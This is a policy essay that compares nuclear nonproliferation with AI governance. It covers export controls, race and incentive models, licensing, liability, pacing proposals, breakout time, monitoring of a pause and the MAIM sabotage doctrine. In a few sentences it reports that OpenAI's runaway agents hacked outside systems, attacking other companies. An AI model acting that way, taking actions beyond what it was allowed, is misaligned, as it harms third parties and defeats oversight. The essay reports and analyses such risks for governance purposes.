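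AI research started out far more open than nuclear physics. Companies have published many of their methods, and DeepSeek released R1's weights along with a paper on how it trained the model. Sastry and colleagues expected the leading developers to disclose less over time, and pointed out that OpenAI had already revealed much less about GPT-4 than about GPT-2. But know-how also spreads when researchers change jobs, and California, where many of them work, refuses to enforce most contracts that forbid an employee to join a competitor. A company can sue over stolen documents, but a former employee will still remember which experiments failed, and that knowledge may be the most valuable part.

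American law treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen thinks of it. No comparable rule covers AI, and officials would have trouble enforcing one. In the 1970s the American government tried and failed to restrict RSA, an encryption method that university mathematicians had worked out. Scher suggests that inspectors could review sensitive AI papers before publication, much as a committee of American physicists did for fission papers from 1940. He guesses that an outright legal ban would cut effort on frontier research to between 1 and 10 per cent of its former level, but calls the figure speculative.

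China has proposed export controls on some of this knowledge. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes a draft of 16 October that lists 23 AI technologies, including some for models, agents and computing clusters. Companies would need permission to deploy restricted models abroad, though foreigners could still use them through websites and apps. The draft exempts anything already public and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until the final list takes effect.

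China's commerce ministry says that most AI technology will remain freely exportable, and the exemptions suggest that it means this. But the draft gives Beijing a way to hold back a future model before its developer publishes it. Two weeks earlier, Fedasiuk (2026) predicted in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier* that the most powerful Chinese models would probably not remain freely downloadable. If so, China and the United States would both be restricting their best models, each for its own reasons, and the case against acting alone would be much weaker.

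The time that restriction has bought so far ranges from a decade to nothing:

| Input | Who holds it | How long restriction has bought | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fissile material and enrichment equipment | States with enrichment or reprocessing plants, and their suppliers | About a decade against Pakistan; Libya never succeeded | Trading companies order centrifuge parts for customers they won't name |
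| Advanced chips | Nvidia, TSMC, ASML and the owners of data centres | Three to four years in chip quality; probably months in what models can do | Chips go missing, Chinese output climbs, or small training runs produce dangerous abilities |
| Weights the developer keeps | The developer | About two months for Claude Mythos Preview | A copy appears online, or a rival's model gives suspiciously similar answers |
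| Weights the developer has released | Anyone with a copy | Nothing after release | People share versions without the safety training |
| Know-how | Researchers and their employers | Little for the bomb, since spies saved the Soviet Union a year or two; unmeasured for AI | Rivals use methods that nobody has published |

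## Giving selfish actors a reason to hold back

Restricting supplies only delays builders, and those that already have chips and know-how will stop only if they decide to. Suppose a company is considering a project that would earn it $10 billion and has a 5 per cent chance of doing $1,000 billion of harm. The company and its owners would suffer a tenth of that harm, and other people the rest. The company expects to gain $10 billion and lose 0.1 × 0.05 × 1,000, or $5 billion. It goes ahead, although the world as a whole expects to lose $50 billion. In general, a selfish actor goes ahead when

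G > s × p × H,

where G is its private gain, s its own share of the harm, p the probability of the harm and H its size. The project in the example pays for the company at any p below 10 per cent. If the company's profit is the only benefit, it is worthwhile for the world only when p is below 1 per cent. Between those two figures, the company and everyone else want different things even if they agree on all the facts.

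A mistaken actor might care about the whole $1,000 billion but believe that p is 0.5 per cent. It expects $5 billion of harm to the world and $10 billion of gain, so it goes ahead. Good evidence that p is 5 per cent would stop this actor but not the selfish company, which already believed that figure.

To stop a selfish company, somebody has to shrink its gain or increase its loss:

| What changes | Company's gain ($ billion) | Company's expected loss ($ billion) | Goes ahead? |
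|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 5 | Yes |
| New evidence puts p at 8 per cent | 10 | 8 | Yes |
| A $20 billion fine, with a 50 per cent chance of detection | 10 | 15 | No |
| The same fine, with a 20 per cent chance of detection | 10 | 9 | Yes |
| Full liability, but the company can pay only $60 billion | 10 | 8 | Yes |
| Full liability, and the company can pay $200 billion | 10 | 15 | No |
| A regulator restricts sales, cutting the profit to $4 billion | 4 | 5 | No |

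### Why most capable states stayed out

States that could build a bomb faced a similar choice, and most decided that it was not worth it. Carl Robichaud argues in Asterisk that this explains the small number of nuclear states better than any technical barrier does. For most governments, a bomb mainly offered protection, which an ally could often provide with fewer drawbacks. The United States promised to defend allies in Europe and Asia that did without nuclear weapons, while the Soviet Union suppressed its own allies' nuclear ambitions. A protector could also threaten to withdraw its support. In the mid-1970s, American officials got South Korea to cancel its purchase of a French reprocessing plant by warning that the whole relationship was at stake.

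Cost also held some governments back. Sweden dropped its weapons programme in the 1960s, partly because bombs would have taken money from the rest of its armed forces. But a government that wanted the bomb badly enough would pay almost anything. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, later prime minister of Pakistan, said his people would "eat grass or leaves" to get one, if they had to.

Some states wanted a bomb mainly in case their neighbours got one. Regional treaties dealt with this fear by letting everyone give up the option together. All 33 countries in Latin America and the Caribbean eventually signed the first such treaty for a populated region, the 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco. Three other states, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, gave up the Soviet weapons left on their soil in return for economic and security assistance. Russia had promised to respect Ukraine's borders as part of that arrangement,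 and its invasions in 2014 and 2022 have made similar promises less convincing.

Scholars disagree about how much each reason mattered. Scott Sagan, in *Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (1996), compares explanations based on security, domestic politics and norms, and finds cases that fit each. Philipp Bleek and Eric Lorber, in *Security Guarantees and Allied Nuclear Proliferation* (2014), found that states with such guarantees were less likely to seek the bomb. Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu's *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016) finds that the NPT had a real effect, even after accounting for the fact that states with little interest in a bomb were more likely to join. Robichaud suspects that the norm against acquiring nuclear weapons mattered most. But Mark Bell, in *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation* (2016), found that most standard explanations poorly predicted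 cases that had not been used to build the statistical model. Only ten states ever got the bomb, and guarantees, treaty membership and pressure tended to occur together, so the data cannot support a firm ranking.

Sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme, and their wider record against determined states is mixed. Nicholas Miller argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that this record is misleading, because governments impose sanctions only after the threat of them has failed. From the late 1970s, states that depended heavily on the United States knew that a weapons programme would bring sanctions, and most never started one. The states that went ahead were those with the least to lose. If Miller is right, penalties for reckless AI projects would work mostly as a threat, and would mainly deter builders that need the goodwill of whoever sets the penalties.

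### The Baruch Plan and the later treaty

The American financier Bernard Baruch presented his plan to the United Nations in June 1946. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with the uranium mines, and no government could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only in the last stage, once controls were working everywhere. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed instead that governments ban and destroy the weapons first and discuss inspection afterward.

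The American order of steps would have required the Soviet Union to stop its own programme and admit inspectors at once, in return for a promise the United States would not have to keep until years later. If the United States had then backed out, only it would have known how to make a bomb. Stalin lost very little by refusing. When the UN's atomic energy commission voted in December, ten members supported the plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained and the plan went no further.

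The NPT, which governments finished negotiating in 1968, required much less of the states that could have wrecked it. By then both superpowers had large arsenals and a shared interest in keeping other countries from getting nuclear weapons. The treaty set no date by which either had to give up any of its own. Other members got help with civil nuclear technology, and Robichaud cites research by the historian Jonathan Hunt on further bargains inside each alliance.

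The treaty was weak at first, "more signal than barrier" in Robichaud's words. France and China did not join until 1992, and the treaty was originally due to last only 25 years, but its members made it permanent in 1995. Governments strengthened the system after shocks such as India's test and the discovery of Iraq's secret programme. Robichaud concludes that people who want to control AI shouldn't despair if the first rules are weak.

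The nuclear system took about three decades to mature, however, and there may not be nearly that long to develop one for AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) worries that in the several years Congress can take to act, AI could go from an amusing toy to the equivalent of "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". A weak first agreement on AI is still worth having, but it needs to include a way for members to tighten it quickly.

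### When the builder is a company

A state that built a bomb bore much of the burden itself, since it paid for the programme, risked sanctions and made itself a target. An AI developer sells its product, and most of the people a catastrophe would hurt don't own shares in the company. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that, in a leaked prospectus for a stock market listing, Anthropic described a path to a value of more than $2 trillion and warned investors that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

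That warning does not prove that Anthropic is a selfish actor. Prospectuses list risks broadly, and a developer may sincerely believe that a less careful rival would take its place. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that, if the company in the example held back, a rival would run the same project. Holding back would then remove only a fifth of the danger, saving the company $1 billion in expected harm instead of $5 billion, and the world $10 billion instead of $50 billion. The company would give up $10 billion in profit to save the world the same amount, so even a developer that cared about everyone equally would have no clear reason to stop. Each of its rivals can reason the same way. Outsiders may never find out which developers are sincere, but a rule that binds all of them would work in either case.

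Companies do not fear invasion, so a nuclear guarantee has no close equivalent for them. Norms may carry over better, because researchers are scarce and can choose their employer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He writes that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice afterwards, but he gives no figures and is describing his own company's influence. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) likes the idea but points out that candidates who want a job may name whatever practice they think will please the employer.

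Norms inside a company can also give way to commercial pressure. Basu mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

### Racing and caution

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built the best-known model of rivalry between developers in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c and chooses a level of precaution s between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its system will be safe. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest value of c − s wins. A team receives 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if the winner causes a disaster. Enmity, e, measures how much a team minds losing.

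Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by d. If the follower accepts defeat, it can expect (1 − e)s, where s is the leader's level of precaution. To overtake, the follower has to cut its own precautions to just below s − d, and its expected payoff is then about s − d. Overtaking is worthwhile when s − d is greater than (1 − e)s, which means when s is greater than d / e. A leader that wants to stay ahead can therefore choose at most

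s = d / e,

or full precautions if its lead is larger than e. With a lead of 0.2 and e at its maximum of 1, the winning system is safe only 20 per cent of the time. If e falls to 0.4, the figure rises to 50 per cent, and if e is 0.2 the leader can afford every precaution.

The number of teams also matters. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each of n teams chooses s = m / (n × e), where m is the range over which capabilities vary. With m and e both equal to 1, a race between two teams ends safely half the time and a race between five teams only a fifth of the time. Surprisingly, two teams do worse if they can see each other's capabilities. The leader is ahead by a third on average, so the winner is safe only a third of the time.

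That would be a problem for inspections, which make rivals more visible to one another. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager found a more mixed result in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), which models a race that the better performer is likely but not certain to win. Information lowers the risk when rivals learn that they are far apart and raises it when they learn that they are close. Which effect is stronger depends on whether it is easier to win by doing better research or by cutting corners. The leading American developers already know from published test scores that they are close. Inspectors could also confirm that a rival is taking precautions, which a developer needs to know before it can safely slow down.

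In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe apply the trade-off between safety and speed to rival states and examine how the gap between them affects the danger. As a follower catches up, the leader has less room for caution. But a follower far behind has a strong reason to gamble, because it would almost certainly lose by being careful. A government that keeps a rival well behind may therefore make its own developers safer but the rival's more reckless.

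These models leave out a lot. In the first, one team takes the whole prize, but several AI companies can make money at once, so e between them is probably well below 1. A team with e equal to 1 would consider a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster, which is hard to believe of most developers. Precautions may also help a company sell its product. Nick Reese, a former American homeland security official quoted in ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), suggests judging AI companies like airlines, by whether they avoid crashes. That works for failures that hurt customers, but customers have little reason to pay extra to protect strangers.

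### Licences, liability and shared benefits

Licensing reduces the gain from recklessness. If a company needs approval before it can sell a model, skipping safety work no longer brings in revenue sooner, and a company caught cheating may lose permission to sell everything else. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a September draft of a US bill that would have imposed a duty of care on developers and overridden state AI laws. By 4 December, Congress had three serious bills that would leave stronger state laws in place, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up an evaluation system for advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to full licensing because it would require developers to get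 approval before every release of an advanced model.

Requiring approval only at release comes too late for some dangers. OpenAI's runaway agents attacked other companies before any release that a regulator could have blocked. Amodei's November proposal would let the government block training and internal use as well as sales. Lifland (2026) supports that power in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* but expects contested judgement calls, because nobody can yet measure the risk well enough to avoid them.

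Liability forces a company to pay for the harm it does to others, which pushes s in the formula towards 1. A major advantage is that no official has to estimate p in advance. But a company can't pay more than it has, and nobody would be left to sue after a catastrophe that killed everyone. Liability alone would deter the company in the example only if it stood to lose at least $100 billion in damages.

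Compulsory insurance could help, because the insurer would charge for the risk before the project began. In the example, a fair premium for the harm to other people would be 5 per cent of $900 billion, or $45 billion, and the company would drop the project. But an insurer would have to estimate p, and hardly any could pay a $900 billion claim. Nuclear power raised a similar problem. American companies were unwilling to build reactors without a cap on what operators would owe after an accident, so Congress set one in 1957. The cap made it easier to build reactors but left the public carrying part of the risk.

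Amodei wants to add regulation to existing liability law, and he would not let a company escape a lawsuit by showing it had complied with the regulations. Mowshowitz agrees, calling liability vital but not enough on its own.

Governments can also reward restraint. Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) adapts the bargain behind the NPT to a group of states led by the United States and its allies. Members would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits with one another and cooperate to stop outsiders from undercutting them, partly by controlling the chip supply. For a country with no frontier developer, joining may well be a better deal than paying for one. China would gain less because it already has developers close to the frontier.

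The name recalls Atoms for Peace, the programme President Eisenhower proposed in 1953 to share civil nuclear technology. That programme is also a warning, because the reactors and training it provided brought many countries closer to a bomb. Matthew Fuhrmann argues in *Atomic Assistance* (2012) that civil nuclear aid made weapons programmes more likely. Sending chips would carry much of this risk. Sharing access to a model that stays on its developer's machines would avoid most of it, because the developer could withdraw that access, but a government might reasonably hesitate to rely on a service that a foreign company can switch off.

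### Pacing the frontier

If each developer keeps going because the others do, they might agree to slow down together. Amodei proposed this on 12 September 2026 under the name "pacing". By pacing he means taking enough time to make each model safe and letting outside evaluators confirm it, without halting development. His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees.
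2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limit how fast they advance.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, China above all.

*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that three rivals responded within nine hours. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", Sam Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier, and Demis Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed work. Altman also said that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do. OpenAI then joined Anthropic in promising to admit evaluators. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026).

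Two months after the agreement on the word "pacing", Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complained that no one knew what it meant or how to carry it out. Competition law is another obstacle, because companies that jointly agree to hold back a product can look like a cartel. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported on one attempt to remove this obstacle. Altman said OpenAI could start its safety work without waiting for an exemption. A company can take its own precautions that way, but the models of racing suggest that the joint limit is the hard part.

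On 29 September, President Trump gathered the industry's leaders to sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia all signed. The one-page document calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", so a signatory that breaks it risks little more than embarrassment. The accord vaguely mentions future laws, which could lead to something stronger, and Amodei called the accord only "a start". A White House body called the SI Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. The United States and China have also taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

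Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, independent testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing the frontier as a whole. The speed limit is the most concrete. For 60 to 90 days after training a significantly stronger model, a developer would be barred from using it to help build later models. Anthropic will try a 14-day version voluntarily.

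Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, put these waiting periods into its forecasting model. Applying the longer period to every improvement from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Applying the 14-day wait throughout would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. Anthropic is also postponing a large training run by six weeks, but Lifland expects this to delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. These estimates are medians from very wide ranges, and they depend on a model of a process nobody has seen.

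Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day offer grossly inadequate. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of models separate today's systems from far more dangerous ones. Six waits would then add at most 84 days, which is little protection. The offer is more useful as a trial, because Anthropic will learn what it gives up by following such a rule and evaluators will learn whether they can check compliance.

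### Whom the proposals serve

The companies proposing these rules would also be bound by them, and some critics think they would profit from them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but says that each part of the plan benefits Anthropic. The company would like the government to require everyone to do the testing and auditing that Anthropic already does. Karpf also notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, challenged Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, people would know that the proposal was "just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to get rules that favour the leading companies.

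A rule can benefit its sponsor and still be a good rule. We can learn more about a company's motives from what it offers to give up. A selfish company would make promises that require no sacrifice, so a promise is evidence of restraint only if keeping it requires one. OpenAI's delayed listing is therefore some evidence of restraint, though Altman also argued that the company would be better off doing its safety work while privately owned. Fourteen days is much weaker evidence.

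Karpf's criticism of the evaluators is harder to answer. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who sit inside banks, but banks admit supervisors because the law requires it. Karpf predicts that evaluators who work beside Anthropic's staff for a fraction of the pay will eventually apply for jobs there, and that if the company's backers match the pay, the evaluators will depend on those backers. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. The bills in Congress would answer part of this by giving a regulator legal power over the companies, but they would not by themselves close the pay gap.

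The other suspicion is that pacing serves the United States. Amodei writes that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China, because otherwise Chinese projects would pull ahead. The best Chinese open-weight model trails by about three months. If that is the whole lead, American companies have far less than the extra year or two Amodei hopes for. He wants to hold China back with export controls, but Lifland doubts that this is enough. Lifland thinks making the risk very low requires many years of slowdown, and therefore a deal with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that the United States is serious.

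Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, objects that Amodei asserts more than demonstrates the danger of a Chinese lead. A better model does not by itself build drones, train engineers or run factories, so anyone warning of such a lead has to say which capability matters and for how long. He adds that a large American lead could provoke the conflict it is meant to prevent, because China might act against Taiwan or American AI projects before the lead became permanent.

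*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently in second place. Stalin refused the Baruch Plan for much the same reason. The deal therefore has to be mutual, and the United States should be prepared to encourage it with "the threat of throttling", or holding China back. This threat makes racing alone less attractive, but it works only if China believes the pressure will end once it agrees. By Miller's account of sanctions, China is also a poor target, because it has already started and can retaliate, for instance by withholding the rare earth metals that American manufacturers need.

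The missile treaties of the Cold War suggest a less ambitious way to begin. Amodei points out that they capped arsenals but left each side able to deter the other. Of the possible agreements with China, he thinks a speed limit on self-improving AI would be the hardest to reach, and shared testing of models before release somewhat easier. He considers a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, the most feasible. Neither country would have to give up a lead to accept such a ban.

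## Responding before a violator succeeds

Some builders will cross the limit despite the penalties. Other governments then have to stop them before they succeed. For nuclear weapons, governments have long tried to estimate how much time they would have.

### Breakout time

Breakout time is how long a state would need, after deciding to build a bomb, to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one. It depends on how many centrifuges the state has and how far it has already enriched its uranium. It doesn't include the time needed to build the weapon itself, which could be anywhere from several months to more than a year. Before the 2015 deal with Iran, American officials put the country's breakout time at two to three months. The negotiators chose limits on centrifuges and uranium stocks that would lengthen it to about a year. The United States left the deal in 2018, Iran began to exceed the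 limits in 2019, and by 2024 American officials put its breakout time at one or two weeks.

Other governments can't use all of this time, because they first have to notice:

response window = breakout time − time to detect the breakout.

If inspectors need a month to notice a breakout, one that takes a year leaves eleven months to respond. A two-week breakout may leave no time, since the state could finish between monthly checks.

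### North Korea, Iraq and Iran

The NPT lets a member leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice in March 1993, during its dispute with the IAEA over the suspected waste sites, and suspended the notice a day before it took effect. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. Inspectors monitored the freeze for eight years. In late 2002 the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium, and North Korea expelled the inspectors. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the treaty and argued that it owed only one more day's notice. As Finke points out, the United Nations does not accept the withdrawal as legitimate, and no other member has used the clause.

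North Korea tested its first bomb in October 2006, so other governments had almost four years to respond, but they had no response they were willing to use. China opposed strong measures, and South Korea's capital lies within range of North Korean artillery, so an attack on the reactor could have started a war. The UN Security Council didn't impose sanctions until 2006. The freeze was the most successful part of the effort because it stopped plutonium production for eight years, but North Korea still looked for another route to a bomb.

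On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it had started running. Iraq could not use it to make plutonium, and ten years later it still had no bomb. But Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), argues that while the attack forced Iraq onto a slower and harder technical path, it also persuaded Saddam Hussein to start a determined secret weapons programme, which Iraq had not had before. IAEA inspectors missed this programme until 1991. Israel had more success in Syria, where it bombed a secret reactor in 2007 and the government never rebuilt it.

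The largest such attack began on 13 June 2025, when Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and the United States soon joined in. Over 12 days they destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be running, according to Murphy (2026), in *Explainer-The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme*. Both governments argued that Iran was getting too close to a bomb. The IAEA had no credible indication of a coordinated weapons programme, but it estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 per cent. Reaching that level takes most of the work needed to produce weapons-grade uranium. The stockpile would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, a little over ten times the IAEA's significant quantity.

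Nobody outside Iran has been able to account for this uranium since. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that in November 2026 inspectors still had no access to the bombed sites, and that their only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power station. Iran had also declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June. The IAEA planned to inspect it the next day, but the bombing started that day. *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (Reuters, 2026) quotes a confidential report in which the agency admits that it does not know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material.

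A second war began on 28 February 2026, and attackers hit nuclear facilities again, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. By July, satellite images showed repairs at two sites, Parchin and Pickaxe Mountain, but none at Isfahan, Fordow or Natanz (The Jerusalem Post's *Iran attempting to restore nuclear sites damaged in war*). In August, experts in Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* thought Iran might still have enough material for up to ten bombs.

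The strikes clearly reduced Iran's capacity to enrich uranium at the sites other governments knew about. They also ended inspections of the uranium that would matter most in a breakout. Outsiders don't know where that uranium is or whether Iran has working centrifuges, so they can't tell whether Iran is now further from a bomb. A government considering an attack should count this loss of knowledge among the drawbacks.

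### A pause that gets harder to police

An AI agreement would also need to leave enough time to respond to a violation. Nobody has enforced such an agreement yet, so estimates of that time have to come from models. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, considers two rival powers that agree to pause frontier development and asks how long each would have to react if the other secretly resumed.

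One power leads and the other follows. Each has a level of capability on a scale that starts at 0, when AI can automate the engineering work in machine learning, and ends at 1, when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. The follower improves through its own research and through diffusion, meaning that it picks up methods the leader has already discovered. Its progress per month is

a × e^(γt) × p + δ × (F − B).

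The first half of the formula describes the follower's own research, which starts at speed a. The factor e^(γt) is the growth of the follower's research capacity over t months. Better models also speed up research, so the multiplier p rises from 1 at the bottom of the scale to 10 at the top. The second half describes diffusion, which each month closes a share δ of the gap between the leader's capability, F, and the follower's, B.

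In Gan's example, the follower starts six months behind. Diffusion closes 10.6 per cent of the gap each month and at first accounts for 81 per cent of the follower's progress. If the leader halts, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, twice its original lag, because it has less to copy as it gets closer and must cover the last stretch mostly through its own slower research.

While both countries respect a pause, the gap between them stays the same, but both keep installing chips. Gan assumes that computing capacity doubles every six months and that quadrupling compute doubles research speed, so the speed at which each country could do research doubles every year. A follower that starts cheating after two years can therefore do research four times as fast as one that cheats on the first day. The time it needs to catch up falls from 12 months if it cheats at the start of the pause to 8.61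 months if it cheats after one year and 5.74 months after two.

This suggests that limiting the growth of computing capacity, as well as its use, could preserve the time available to respond. Without growth in research capacity, the catch-up time in the model would not shrink during the pause. It would also start above 12 months, since even halving the growth of the follower's research capacity raises it to 13.3 months. Gan treats the growth as given and asks how long the two powers would keep paying for enough monitoring to deter cheating.

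The answer depends on what each side stands to gain. On Gan's scale, mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, a successful secret advance 3.2, and an open race 1. A country caught cheating ends up in the race. If it has a probability q of being caught in time, cheating is worth

1 × q + 3.2 × (1 − q),

which falls to 2.5 when q is about 32 per cent. Monitoring therefore has to give at least that chance of detection within the response window, and a shorter window requires more intensive monitoring. Neither country will spend more on monitoring than the 1.5 it gains by avoiding a race. At the cost Gan assumes, these two conditions can both hold only if the window is at least 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time drops below that after 18.9 months of the pause.

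Changing the inputs moves that date a long way:

| Change to Gan's example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs two months to restart its programme | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
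| The leader expects 55 per cent of the control after a race, not half | 10.8 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

Shared safety research helps because it makes cooperation less dangerous and so more valuable. The example stops applying at 31.8 months because Gan's pause lasts 36 months, and from that point the leader would restart on schedule before a cheat could catch up. That limit does not mark a breakdown in cooperation. In a separate test, Gan varied inputs one at a time and found that compute growth and the cost of monitoring moved the date most. The speed of AI progress hardly mattered. Doubling the time AI needs to climb the scale moved the date only from 18.9 to 19.1 months.

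These dates depend on assumed inputs and are not forecasts. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are judgements by the AI Futures Project, and Gan chose the other settings to fit them. The values of 2.5, 3.2 and 1 are illustrative, as is the cost of monitoring. Gan also assumes that the leader would need 12 months to gain a decisive advantage by cheating, however long the pause had lasted. If that time shrinks too, cooperation can hold only until month 12.4.

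The lag may already be too generous. In December 2026 the best Chinese open-weight model was about three months behind the public frontier. For a follower whose own research runs at a constant speed, Gan gives a simpler formula for the catch-up time,

ln(1 + u) / δ,

where u is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader halts. With a three-month lag and the rate of diffusion that turns a six-month lag into a 12-month catch-up, the formula gives just under four months. At Gan's original monitoring cost that is too short for an agreement even to begin. At half the cost it is barely enough.

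In the model, when monitoring is barely enough to deter a rational government, an attempt to cheat would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. Even if both countries paid as much as they were willing to, inspectors would have only about an even chance of catching the follower within 12 months. Those odds may be acceptable if the worst outcome is losing some influence to a rival, but they offer poor protection if one secret project could cause a catastrophe.

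Everything above depends on the leader being willing to restart if it catches the follower cheating. Gan's main example assumes less danger than the AI Futures Project does. With that group's figures, a race ends in catastrophe 80 per cent of the time, and a leader that discovers cheating would rather keep pausing than race. The follower can predict this, so no amount of monitoring deters it. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less deadly. After about six months the threat to restart becomes believable, and cooperation can hold from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Governments that think a race would probably kill everyone need some other threat to deter cheating.

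### How much notice to give

A country can also leave an agreement openly. Finke recommends that a treaty limiting AI training allow withdrawal on four months' notice. He imagines a country outside the treaty that used to be far behind but has just acquired enough chips for a training run at the treaty's limit and begun building a data centre for them. The members need to be free of the treaty by the time the data centre is ready, or the outsider could overtake them while they are still bound. The fastest current plan for a gigawatt-scale data centre allows 12 months, but the quickest large site so far took about four.

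About 28 per cent of 86 international agreements in an earlier study had a shorter notice period. In his estimate, Finke assumes that members can't predict or prevent an outsider's build-up of chips, and that builders don't get faster. He would leave out the withdrawal clause if every country able to build frontier AI had joined.

A four-month notice period suits the case of an outsider that still has to build a data centre. A member that wants to leave may already have one, and then only the notice period delays it. North Korea showed that a determined government gives such a requirement little weight. Notice is still valuable when a government respects it, because the other members can use the time to negotiate or to restart their own programmes. A longer period would give diplomats more time but also leave members exposed to the outsider for longer.

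### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal for a stronger threat comes from Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025). They expect that if a rival came close to dominating the world through AI, a state would sabotage the rival's project before it succeeded. If every major power knows this, none has much to gain from trying to dominate. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. States could start with spying and covert interference in training runs, move on to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and bomb the data centres only if all else failed.

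The name MAIM (mutual assured AI malfunction) copies mutual assured destruction, and both ideas depend on rivals staying vulnerable to one another. But a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, when it has little left to lose, while a state using MAIM has to strike first, in peacetime, against a project that has not yet harmed anybody. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, accept this difference and compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. They argue that critics are therefore wrong to judge MAIM by the standards of nuclear retaliation, because a saboteur does not need weapons that survive a first strike, and the threat can work even if nobody can prove who carried out the sabotage.

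In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that a state would see the danger in time. A nuclear attack is hard to mistake, but a developer could spread its training over several sites or hide a data centre underground. Even a rival with a good view of the buildings might misjudge what the AI inside them could do. The essay for the Modern War Institute compares this with the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949. American and British weather aircraft collected radioactive particles from the test on paper filters, and some senior officials in Washington still refused to believe that the Soviet Union had the bomb. A superintelligence would leave no such particles to collect.

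Hendrycks and Khoja reply that frontier projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to bury easily, and that most laboratories have weak security against spies. This is a good answer for now, but it will become weaker if the compute needed for a dangerous system keeps falling, because projects that a rival could not see and bomb would then matter too.

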